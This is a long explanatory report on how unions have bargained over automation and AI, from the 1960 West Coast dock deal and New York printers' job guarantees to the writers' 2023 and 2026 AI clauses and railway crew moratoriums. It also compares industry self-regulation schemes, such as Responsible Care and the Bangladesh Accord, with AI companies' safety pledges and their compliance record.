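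The union had won a better guarantee than the one it had dropped, but it did not regain control over how employers used machines. Johnston, in the Journal of Labor and Society, concludes that the strike did little to settle who controlled the pace of mechanization. Under the 1973 contract, employers could also still withhold $115,385 for each week the union was in breach.

### From work rules to automated terminals

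The 1960 deal covered loading and unloading ships, but longshoremen also kept track of cargo, planned how to load each vessel and repaired equipment. Levinson (2012) explains in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* that containers let companies move much of this work onto computers or to sites miles inland. Nobody had foreseen that in 1960, and the union has been contesting who should do such work ever since. In 2012 a strike by a few hundred clerks disrupted the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach because thousands of dockworkers honoured their picket lines.

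In the 2002 and 2008 contracts, the longshoremen's union accepted further technology in exchange for the work that came with it. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019) gives the employers' account. The letter defends an automation project, but it quotes the contracts at length. In 2002, after a ten-day shutdown of the ports, the union accepted bar-code scanners, satellite tracking and software that reads container numbers. In return, when employers used such technology for work the contract covered, they had to assign that work to longshoremen on the docks.

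The 2008 contract went much further. It recognised that robotic terminals would displace "traditional longshore work and workers", and in return gave the union the maintenance and repair of present and future cargo equipment, except at listed terminals. The coast arbitrator, John Kagel, called this a "quid pro quo" in 2010. The exchange favoured the employers, because terminals automate to employ fewer people, and the repair crew will normally be smaller than the workforce it replaces.

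The union found out how much it had conceded when it asked for more staff on the automated stacking cranes at the TraPac terminal in Los Angeles. In May 2014 Kagel refused, partly because the cranes ran robotically at least 70% of the time. Under a 1957 rule known as "favored nations", any term the union grants to one member of the employers' association must be available to all of them. Once TraPac and a terminal in Long Beach had automated, every other terminal could demand the same terms.

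APM Terminals automated its Pier 400 in Los Angeles. The union had already given up its contractual objection to automation in exchange for pay and job guarantees, so its local tried to stop the project in 2019 by appealing a port permit. The Pacific Maritime Association called the appeal an end-run around the contract and pointed out that the union had never challenged the right to automate in arbitration, only the staffing.

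The employers also claimed that union jobs at Los Angeles and Long Beach had risen by more than 60% since 2002. The increase shows that trading away the limit had not wiped out union jobs there, but not that automation creates jobs, because only two terminals had automated and the ports' trade could have grown for other reasons. Even so, Air Freight News reported that resistance to automation was helping to delay a new contract in 2023.

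### What the two coasts' numbers leave out

One way to judge the 1960 deal is to compare the ILWU with the East and Gulf coast union, the ILA, which resisted new methods for longer. The first two rows below use figures for both coasts published by Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's former research director, as reproduced in Air Freight News. In the third row, the 1960 count comes from the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Annual Report* (1960) and the 1970 count from Freeman's *Working-Class New York* (2021).

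| Registered workforce | 1960 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast | 16,002 | 14,381 | −10% |
| East and Gulf coasts, as reported | 27,998 | 18,197 | −35% |
| Port of New York, including checkers | 29,952 | 21,600 | −28% |

The second row is probably mislabelled. It gives a figure for the whole of the East and Gulf coasts, but New York alone had more registered workers than that in 1960. The figure may cover only New York, perhaps without the checkers.

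Even correct totals would not show which strategy was better. A register counts the people allowed to work, and officials can shorten it for their own reasons. The Waterfront Commission, a public agency created to clean up hiring in New York, removed 3,474 people from its register in 1959 because they had worked or looked for work on too few days. On the West Coast, the union and the employers jointly restricted entry, and hours worked fell by 17% over the decade while the register fell by only 10%.

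The two strategies were also more alike than they look. In 1964 the ILA accepted smaller work gangs in return for a guarantee of 1,600 hours' pay a year for New York longshoremen who reported regularly for work. Meanwhile, trade with Asia was growing and aircraft were taking passengers and freight from New York's piers, so the West Coast might have kept more of its dockworkers whatever the union had signed.

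### The printers' lifetime guarantee

New York's newspaper printers had an even stronger limit to trade. Local 6 of the International Typographical Union held what Freeman calls a virtual veto over automation in the rooms where printers set type. Its members could insist on resetting advertisements that had arrived ready to print, which cost the publishers $1.2 million a year, according to *The Long Goodbye* (Sherman, 2012). After a 114-day strike in 1962–63, the union won strict limits on typesetting from punched tape, a ban on layoffs caused by the tape and a share of the savings.

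The printers' local was in a much weaker position by 1974. That May, the Daily News printed without its printers, whose dispute the other newspaper unions did not fully support. Two months later, the local still won lifetime job guarantees at the Daily News and The New York Times for 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes (History of Information, *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*). In return, the publishers could automate without limit for the eleven years of the contract, abolish old work rules and let the workforce shrink as people left. They also offered $2,500 to anyone who agreed to retire. Members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41 (TIME, *The Press*).

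Publishers could almost do without the union, but the large sums they paid it could still save them money, as an invented example shows. Suppose a newspaper employs 1,000 printers at $20,000 a year each, and new machines would let it manage with 200. If the limit stays, the 800 unneeded jobs cost $16 million a year, or $320 million over 20 years. If the paper instead guarantees every printer's job but doesn't replace those who leave, and 100 leave each year, it pays for 800 surplus printers in the first year, 700 in the second and none by the ninth, for a total of $72 million. The publisher saves $248 million before the cost of the machines. No printer loses any pay, but nobody new is hired into the 800 jobs.

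Real newspapers changed about as quickly. The Times last set an issue on Linotype machines, which cast type from molten metal, on 2 July 1978, less than four years after the deal. By 1981 the Daily News had half as many printers as when it began using the new system. Helen Zalph, a printer there, said in History Matters' interview *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft* that the remaining printers were doing almost double the work or more.

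Zalph also described how the union lost track of the work it still formally controlled. In the old composing room, anyone but a printer who touched metal type was "chased right off the floor". Once reporters had their own terminals, proofreading and correcting stories officially remained printers' work, but printers could not see whether reporters were doing it, so the rule was no longer effective.

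The guarantee protected individual workers but not their union. Freeman writes that the International Typographical Union survived only by merging with the much larger Communications Workers of America. Automation also let managers publish while most of their workers were on strike, which helped the Daily News and the New York Post attack their remaining unions two decades later. Pressmen, drivers and reporters had lost a powerful ally through the deal and received no money from it.

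The Washington Post signed a similar contract in 1974. About a fifth of its printers with regular positions took a buyout, according to APWU (2003), an article from the American Postal Workers Union.

### Sharing the gains or selling other people's jobs

An economist would probably call both deals efficient renegotiation. When a rule costs an employer more than it is worth to the workers, the employer can pay them enough to give it up that both sides are better off. This argument is strongest for rules that make the employer pay for unproductive work, such as unpacking and repacking a pallet. Fairley, who took part in the 1960 negotiations on the union's side, said in 1979 that nobody had been laid off, earnings had risen, and members had "a unique degree of lifetime security".

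Workers who refuse to drop their opposition in exchange for compensation can also end up with nothing. In 1954 the American Safety Razor Company decided to move its Brooklyn factory to Virginia. The union verbally agreed to a package of severance, early retirement and relocation pay but kept campaigning against the move, and the company refused to put the package in a contract until the campaign stopped. Freeman writes that workers then occupied the plant for two weeks to get the promises in writing. They stayed on strike after they left, and the company withdrew the package. Six months after the factory closed, 74% of the members the union surveyed were still unemployed. Relocation is not automation, but in both cases a union can perhaps win compensation for giving up its power to obstruct only while the employer needs its cooperation.

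The opposing argument is that current members hold a limit in trust for those who will need it later. Eric Hoffer, a writer who worked as a San Francisco longshoreman, said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" the conditions it had inherited. On this view, a vote among current members cannot make the sale fair, because future workers have no say in it. Carlsson writes that more than a third of those voting opposed the 1960 deal, and that younger workers were its sharpest critics.

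The strength of this objection depends on who was absent. It is fairly weak for people who might have become printers in 1990. They could train for something else, and New York City gained 321,500 non-farm jobs between 1955 and 1969. Freeman found that many manual workers hoped their children would do easier work. He also doubts that unions could have slowed the decline of such trades more than modestly, though he shows that few people in the 1960s foresaw how badly the city's economy would soon do.

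The objection is much stronger for Class B longshoremen. They were already working on the docks under the rules that the 1960 deal changed, so including them would not have required anyone to predict the future. They got work only after the Class A men and did much of the least pleasant labour, and Boyden reports that they had no vote in the union. The 1972 settlement gave them half a guarantee, which showed that the parties could have covered them all along.

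Workers who gave up limits also fared differently depending on what they received in return. In 1960 the union gave up its work rules permanently, but the guarantee it received ran for less than six years. In 2019 the Pacific Maritime Association was still quoting the employers' right to use "labor-saving devices". A promise to a named person lasted longer. Zalph's job guarantee was to continue after the eleven-year contract ended, for as long as she wanted to work. But such a promise does not protect the next person in the job.

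On the docks, payments tied to use of the technology have lasted longest. A charge on each ton or container brings in more as employers use the technology more, while a fixed $5 million a year could not grow as containers replaced loose cargo. According to Levinson, New York longshoremen were still receiving money from a container tax in 2005 for work that containers had displaced decades earlier.

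## What happens when an agreement expires

New York's printers negotiated job guarantees that would outlast their contract. But most limits on AI are in agreements that expire on a fixed date. Whether the limits still apply after that date depends on federal law and sometimes on a few words in the clause.

### What survives the end date

The old terms generally stay in force until bargaining reaches a deadlock, but the duty to arbitrate is an exception. In *Litton Financial Printing Div. v. NLRB* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that this duty does not automatically extend to later disputes, because arbitration depends on consent and the parties consented only for the life of the contract. The union's promise not to strike generally lapses too, so the union regains its strongest source of leverage.

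Litton printed cheques in Santa Clara, California, using two processes. Nearly a year after its union contract expired in 1979, it shut down one process and laid off 10 of its 42 workers without telling the union. Six of the 10 were among the plant's most senior staff, and the old contract had protected seniority in layoffs if "aptitude and ability" were equal. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Litton did not have to arbitrate the layoffs.

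After a contract expires, a union can still arbitrate a complaint about events before the end date, a right that workers had already earned, such as severance pay for past service, or a right that the contract shows was meant to continue. Few AI rules meet any of these conditions. If Politico's contract had expired before the company launched Report Builder, the company's duty to give notice would probably have continued during bargaining, but the union would have had to complain to the NLRB instead of an arbitrator. That can be very slow. The NLRB found that Litton should have bargained over the layoffs, but only in 1987, about seven years after the workers lost their jobs.

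SAG-AFTRA (2023) explained this loss to its members when they voted on the deal that followed their 2023 strike. It told them that if they rejected the deal, the terms of the 2020 contracts would still apply, but the arbitration clause would not. The union could then arbitrate claims that arose after those contracts ended only if the producers agreed. Rejecting the deal would also have left actors without its new AI protections.

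Unions can keep arbitration in force after a contract expires if employers agree. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that the parties can draft an arbitration clause to last until the next contract or until bargaining reaches a deadlock.

A limit can also end because of how its clause is worded. *PG Publishing Co., Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (Jordan, 2023) concerned a promise of five shifts a week at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette "for the balance of the Agreement, ending March 31, 2017". In 2018, during negotiations for a new contract, the newspaper began moving from print to digital and laid off two paperhandlers covered by the promise. The NLRB held that the guarantee had continued. The federal appeals court disagreed because the clause included its own end date. The newspaper still had to bargain over the effects of going digital.

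Under the NLRB's test, a term continues unless the union has clearly and unmistakably agreed that it will not. OnLabor's *The Third Circuit Reminds Us Why Courts Should Defer to Agencies* objects that the court's approach could make a union give up a term by accident. AI clauses face this risk because a negotiator could easily add "during the term of this Agreement" out of habit.

Expiry can weaken the employer's position too. In 2020 the NLRB ruled that contract provisions letting an employer change working conditions without bargaining end when the contract expires, unless the contract explicitly extends them, according to the National Law Review. A newspaper that had relied on such a provision to introduce one AI tool would have to bargain before introducing another after the contract expired.

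### The writers' terms of 2023

The Writers Guild of America won its first AI rules after its 2023 strike. The memorandum recording the deal (WGA, 2023) provides that AI is not a writer, so AI-generated text is not "literary material", the contract's term for the work it covers. Writers' pay and credit depend on what counts as literary material.

For example, a studio might use AI to generate a complete screenplay, hire a writer to revise it, and try to pay only the rewrite fee. The rule requires the studio to pay at least the minimum for a screenplay, plus a supplement for working without assigned material, and the AI draft cannot reduce the writer's credit. These protections apply only to AI text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited, so the studios also promised not to publish such text to avoid them.

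A studio must tell a writer if material it supplies was produced by generative AI. The studio cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script, though it can require software that checks for plagiarism. Writers who want to use AI need the studio's consent.

The AI article removes much of what a studio could save by generating a script and paying a writer less to fix it, but it does not itself forbid generating one. Its protection could weaken as the software improves, because a studio with a draft that needs no fixing may not hire a writer at all.

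Each side reserved its rights on AI training, which remained unresolved. Under the article, writers can still argue that the right to train AI on their scripts is one they kept when they sold their work.

### What the 2026 renewal changed

WGA (2026), the memorandum of 4 April that renewed the contract, keeps the 2023 protections and adds a requirement that a studio notify the Guild in writing if it licenses scripts for AI training. If the Guild asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any".

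The Guild's notice clause, like the actors' 2026 clause, covers only paid licences to outside companies for public, commercial AI systems. Training by the studio itself or a sister company therefore requires no notice. The clause sets no deadline for notice, and the duty arises when a studio "grants" a licence, so the Guild may learn of a deal only after the studio has signed it. Dockworkers, by contrast, are entitled to notice before a terminal buys equipment.

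The Guild can ask for a share of the licence fee but cannot block the licence. The WGA's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the duty as written notice "including any remuneration for writers". Readers could take this to mean that writers will be paid, but the memorandum provides only for a discussion.

It is still unresolved whether AI developers may train on scripts without permission, and the Guild is pursuing the question outside the contract. In October 2026 its western branch joined two court briefs supporting The New York Times in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. A ruling for the newspaper could strengthen the writers' position well before their next negotiations, but a loss could make the rights they reserved worth much less.

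The Guild negotiated all this while its health fund was under severe financial pressure. WGA (2026), the Guild's summary of the deal, reports that the plan's in-network costs had risen 13% a year since 2019 while the industry had shrunk. A writer qualified for coverage by earning $46,759 a year, but had to earn nearly $190,000 for contributions to cover the average cost of care.

The Guild projects that the new contract will bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. Writers will contribute too. Most minimum fees rose by only 1.5% in the first year, and starting in 2027, a member's out-of-pocket maximum for in-network care under the main plan rises from $1,000 to $2,500.

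A union that urgently needs hundreds of millions of dollars for health care is poorly placed to hold out for a veto over AI licences as well, though the memorandum does not show that the Guild gave up AI demands to get this money. Members ratified the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38% in favour (WGA, 2026). They were voting on the whole package, so the margin is weak evidence of what they thought of the AI terms.

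The memorandum also renews "all sunset clauses", provisions that would otherwise have expired with the old contract. One is a 2023 letter that requires streaming services to give the Guild viewing figures. Most of the AI article has no expiry wording of its own, so if the next negotiations run past the contract's end, its main rules should stay in force until the talks deadlock.

The studios' promise to meet the Guild at least twice a year to discuss their use of AI may be an exception, because it applies "during the term of this Agreement". A studio could use the reasoning in the Post-Gazette case to argue that the promise ends with the contract, just when the Guild would most want the information. That ruling does not bind the federal courts in California or New York, where a dispute would most likely arise.

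### Whether four years is too long

The writers' contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. The producers listed a four-year term first among their proposals; the previous contract had lasted less than three years. To open the next negotiations, either side must give notice between 31 January and 2 March 2030, 60 to 90 days before the contract expires.

The longer term probably helps writers on the rules for pay and credit, because the studios' bargaining power is likely to grow as AI improves. A contract that ended in 2029 would have let the studios demand weaker rules a year earlier.

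The longer term the Guild accepted is a disadvantage on training, the issue where delay is most likely to do permanent damage. If a studio licenses its script library in 2027, the AI developer can train on it years before the Guild can bargain for a right to refuse. A better clause in 2030 could restrict later licences, but it would be hard to remove what a model had already learned.

### The railway moratoriums

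American railways and their unions tried to settle the size of train crews for decades at a time. Judge Engelhardt (2020), in *BNSF Railway Company v. SMART-TD*, recounts that crews shrank from as many as ten people in the early 1900s to one or two as technology improved. In exchange for smaller crews, the railways offered special allowances and payments into a productivity fund. They also promised "pure attrition", meaning they would eliminate a job only when its holder died, retired or chose to leave.

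Most of the agreements also contained a moratorium clause, which bars either side from reopening a subject until a stated date or event. SMART-TD, the union that represents train crews, dates these clauses to negotiations in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The moratoriums generally lasted until the last protected employee had left, so a young worker who stayed until retirement could keep one in force for about 40 years.

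In 2019 the railways announced they would seek further changes to crew size. The union refused to negotiate because some protected employees were still working. The railways sued, and the outcome depended on a gap in the wording.

| Number of agreements | What the moratorium covered |
|---|---|
| 31 | Attrition, train lengths, allowances and the productivity fund, with no mention of crew size |
| 7 | Crew size, the productivity fund or both |
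| 7 | Nothing, because the agreement had no moratorium or it had expired |

The union argued that the 31 agreements did not need to mention crew size in the moratorium, because regulating crew size was their whole purpose and their article titles referred to it. The railways replied that the moratorium protected only the benefits workers had received for earlier cuts. The seven agreements that did mention crew size in the moratorium helped the railways' case, because they showed that negotiators knew how to include it.

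A federal court in Texas ordered the union to bargain, but the appeals court cancelled the order in August 2020. Under the Railway Labor Act, disputes over the meaning of an existing agreement go to compulsory arbitration, while disputes over new terms go through a "virtually endless" process of negotiation and mediation, during which the old terms stay in force. The appeals court held that an arbitrator first had to decide whether the moratoriums allowed the railways to start that process.

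SMART-TD called the decision "a long-awaited victory", though the railways had wanted arbitration and the union had resisted it. According to SMART-TD, the National Mediation Board, a federal agency, had exercised a rarely used power to put the union's president on the arbitration panel over the union's objections.

In July 2021 the arbitrator ruled that some of the moratoriums did not prevent the railways from proposing smaller crews. SMART-TD's *Arbitrator finds that Section 6 bargaining regarding crew consist can begin* (2021) reports that the ruling affected parts of four large railways, including BNSF and Union Pacific. By then fewer than 100 protected employees remained nationwide, most at or near retirement age. The ruling allowed the railways to demand talks but left every existing crew requirement in place. To change those requirements, the railways still had to persuade the union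 or go through the long statutory process.

A moratorium tied to a shrinking group of workers also gives an employer a cheap way to end it early. If a railway had ten protected workers left, it could offer each of them $300,000 to retire. If all ten accepted, the railway would spend $3 million and gain the right to reopen negotiations on crew size for everyone else, who would receive nothing. But a single worker who refused could keep the moratorium in force.

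### The federal two-person rule

In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration issued a safety rule with its own minimum crew size. The Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) traces the rule to a 2013 disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and 47 people died. The agency had proposed a minimum crew in 2016 but dropped the proposal in 2019.

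The rule generally requires at least two crew members on a train. Smaller railways can continue established one-person operations after giving notice, and can start new ones if the trains carry no hazardous materials. The largest freight railways need the agency's approval, which requires a detailed risk assessment and evidence that one person would be at least as safe as two. The agency invites public comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120 days of receiving the request.

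On 11 August 2026 the court upheld the rule by two votes to one. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, credited the Trump administration with defending the rule, although the agency had dropped the earlier proposal during Trump's first term. The dissenting judge would have struck down the rule as arbitrary, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. NTU, a taxpayers' group, similarly objects in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that no substantial data show that trains need a second person for safety.

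Under the rule, a large freight railway cannot move to one-person crews just by paying the union to agree. West Coast dockworkers could sell their work rules in 1960 because only the employers had to accept the deal. A future administration could repeal the crew rule, but it would have to propose the change publicly and give reasons that could survive a court challenge.

### Who has to act to change a limit

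The writers', newspaper and railway contracts set how long a term lasts in four different ways. These differ most in who has to act to change the term.

| Design | Example | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The writers' contract, which ends on 1 May 2030 | The side that wants a change must bargain for it; after a deadlock, the employer can impose its last offer | The contract ends, and most terms continue without arbitration of new disputes |
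| Automatic continuation | The Post-Gazette contract, which continued "from year to year" | Either side can give notice that it wants a new agreement | The whole contract continues, including arbitration |
| Moratorium | The railway crew-size agreements | Both sides must agree to any change before the moratorium ends | The limit stays |
| Scheduled reopening | The writers' pension option in 2027 and 2028 | The side with the right to reopen must use it by a set date | The existing terms continue |

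Automatic continuation keeps a limit in force if neither side acts, but an employer that wants to end it only has to send written notice on time. According to the NLRB, federal law delays the effect slightly by keeping the existing terms in force for 60 days after notice or until the contract expires, whichever is later.

A moratorium gives much stronger protection because neither side can end it alone by giving notice. But it prevents the union from demanding improvements. That would be a serious drawback for an AI clause written in 2026, since the union might find a gap within a year and have no right to negotiate over it for decades.

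Scheduled reopening usually requires the parties to discuss one subject on a set date while the rest of the contract continues. The writers' pension option is stronger because the Guild can act alone. In the third quarter of 2027, an actuary will project the pension plan's finances for the next ten years. If the plan is likely to fall below a set standard, the Guild can divert up to half a percentage point from the next year's pay rises into pensions. The Guild must give notice by 15 December and has a similar option in 2028.

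The writers could seek a similar option for AI. For example, once a studio had licensed scripts to three AI developers, the Guild could gain the right to approve any further licence. Both sides could count the licences, so they would not have to agree on how capable AI had become. The studios would probably resist, because the pension option mostly moves money they have already agreed to pay, while a right of approval could cost them new income.

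A contract can also set different expiry rules for different clauses. The writers' pay and credit rules could continue automatically, with arbitration, while the training clause came up for renegotiation every year. If those talks failed, the contract would still need a default, such as a pause on new training licences until an arbitrator set the terms.

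## Industry-wide pledges and the firms that break or never sign them

A union can try to fix a weak clause in its next contract, but it has no contract with a rival company that employs none of its members. If that rival automates freely and charges less, employers who accepted a limit will press to loosen it. Industries sometimes respond with a joint pledge, but companies that refuse to sign, or sign and do little, can undermine it.

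### Why shared restraint unravels

When companies fail to police themselves, their whole industry often suffers, as the management scholar Michael Lenox points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004). He names three resulting problems. Free riders don't join but still benefit from the trust that others earn. Adverse selection means that companies with poor records have the most reason to join, since they most need the good name. Moral hazard means that members do less than they promised because nobody is watching.

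Suppose ten AI developers can each spend $5 million a year on careful testing. Each one that tests raises public trust in the industry, which is worth $1 million a year to each of the ten. If all ten test, each gains $10 million, spends $5 million, and comes out $5 million ahead. A developer that quietly stops saves $5 million and loses only $1 million from reduced trust, so it comes out $9 million ahead instead of $5 million. Once six have stopped, the remaining four each lose $1 million a year and would be better off if nobody tested.

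The other developers need a penalty of more than $4 million to keep a developer testing, or more than $8 million if they have only an even chance of catching one that stops. The example leaves out the customers a developer loses while it tests, and including them would raise the necessary penalty. It also doesn't distinguish signatories from outsiders. If customers favor signatories, a company does best by signing and then not testing.

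Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, notes that a company can get benefits such as an association's lobbying without joining. Associations have therefore imposed codes mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry is the standard example. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association later started Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper, the Chronicle, that the programme cost members little and had no means of enforcement (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

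King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used the toxic emissions reports that US plants must file with the government, covering about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. A large solvent factory will always emit more than a small soap factory, so they compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. They then tested whether members' plants improved faster than those of other companies.

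Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were also more likely to join, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Members' emissions did fall, so the result does not mean that Responsible Care caused pollution. Members and non-members may also have differed in ways the study could not measure.

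The association then made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Andrew King, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal report that credits this research with a direct role in the reform. Since certification began on a fixed date and only for members, economists could compare members with other companies before and after that date.

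Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) presented that comparison in a working paper. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no statistically significant average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic examined 1,136 facilities over the same years in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant average effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

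One probable reason is that certifiers checked management systems, so a plant could have a documented procedure for reducing emissions, pass its audit and go on emitting much as before. Neither study proves that certification had no effect, since a small benefit could have gone undetected and some plants may have gained more than others.

The industry's own figures are more favourable. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. But it does not compare members with non-members, so readers cannot tell whether the programme caused the fall.

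### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Private auditors had visited factories in the building to check labour conditions, but they had not been checking the structure. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

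The Accord differed from Responsible Care in almost every relevant respect. A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, appointed a chief safety inspector, whose engineers examined the buildings. The inspector had to publish each report within six weeks, so workers, journalists and rival brands could see which factories had cracked columns or locked exits. Brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs. They also had to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable, because suppliers with thin margins could not otherwise pay for them.

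If a union thought a brand was failing in these duties, it first took the complaint to the committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then go to binding arbitration. The 1958 New York Convention lets courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards, so the unions could have enforced an award against a Swedish or German brand in its home courts.

IndustriALL and UNI used the procedure twice, both times in 2016. They brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, alleging that the brands had not made suppliers meet repair deadlines or helped make the repairs affordable. Both cases settled after more than a year. In the second settlement, in January 2018, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories.

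The settlements kept both brands' names secret, which spared them the embarrassment that deters other companies. The arbitrators also never ruled on the merits, so nobody knows how much a brand must pay a supplier before repairs count as affordable.

By 2018 the inspectors had covered more than 1,600 factories, which had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Most of the factories had missed their original deadlines. The Accord dealt with safety but not wages, and it did not apply to factories that supplied no signatory, such as back-street subcontractors.

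Walmart and Gap never signed the Accord and instead helped set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a company-run programme that unions were not party to. The Alliance also inspected factories and reported that they had completed most repairs, so binding arbitration cannot be the only reason buildings became safer. Both programmes began under intense public pressure. Many factories supplied brands from each, so a brand outside the Accord could have its shirts sewn in a building that Accord members had paid to inspect.

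The Accord was also vulnerable to a government that had not signed it. After litigation in Bangladesh and pressure from the country's government, a new council took over the inspections in 2020, and factory owners held a third of its seats. But the brands and unions kept a binding international agreement and extended it to Pakistan in 2023.

### What the AI companies promised

The joint pledges of AI companies look much more like Responsible Care before 2005 than like the Accord.

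| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main promises | Test models before release, share information on risks, protect unreleased model weights | Set risk thresholds, publish a safety framework, hold back models that cannot stay within the thresholds | Disclose known risks, build shutdown mechanisms, support outside evaluation where appropriate |
| Company signatories | 16 by July 2024 | 20 by November 2025 | 9 or 10, depending on the list |
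| Some that did not sign | xAI, Mistral | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI |
| Deadline | None | Frameworks due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |
| Who could check | Nobody named | Nobody named, though anyone can read a published framework | National authorities, where they have set standards |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

Nvidia and IBM were in the second group to make the White House commitments, and Apple joined last, in July 2024. Some of the eight commitments called for outsiders to examine the companies' systems, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the launch that the commitments did not specify who those outsiders would be.

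The one line in the Paris Call that could become demanding commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. It requires nothing where no authority has set or recognized a standard. The line on incident reporting is weaker, committing signatories only to recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

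Published versions of the Paris call initially differed in both membership and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and states that the declaration is open to new endorsements. The list that Government.nl published a day later adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. The Canadian version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. That is a significant addition to a safety agreement, although the text does not create a body to carry out the verification.

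The United States did not sign, though its Treasury secretary took part in the discussions, Stanciuc reported. Six weeks earlier, on 29 September, President Trump had obtained a separate pledge from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House had announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

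An auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments. But if the auditor confirms only that a company has controls, and does not test what its models do, the audit may change as little as certification did at the chemical plants studied.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed a further pledge in December, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all five of these texts. Google and Meta accepted the American accord but not the Paris one, and Microsoft did the reverse, so neither pledge covers all the leading American developers. More of these developers signed the Seoul pledge, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to *Frontier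 Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

### The compliance record

Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed record for the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own words. Their method counts only public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score badly.

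OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the evidence cut-off, so its score is hard to compare with the others. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and each scored at least 60%. Peer pressure within the Forum could explain their scores, but these are also large companies with more staff to write reports.

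The promise to protect model weights scored worst, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen companies at zero. Secrecy explains part of this, because describing defences in detail would help thieves. Some of the eleven also largely did not develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them. The study cannot distinguish these companies from careless ones. It also cannot show whether a company tested a model because of the pledge or would have done so anyway.

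The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it required signatories to publish a safety framework by a set date. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). None of the eight suffered any formal consequence.

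*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the other twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul pledge, which never required companies to meet nuclear-industry standards. A fairer benchmark is 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion.

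One part of the evaluation bears directly on compliance. Signatories had promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, yet every company scored below 25% on defining the level of risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several also judged risk relative to their competitors. If each developer may accept whatever extra risk its rivals have already created, all of them can gradually lower their standards while still following their own written policies.

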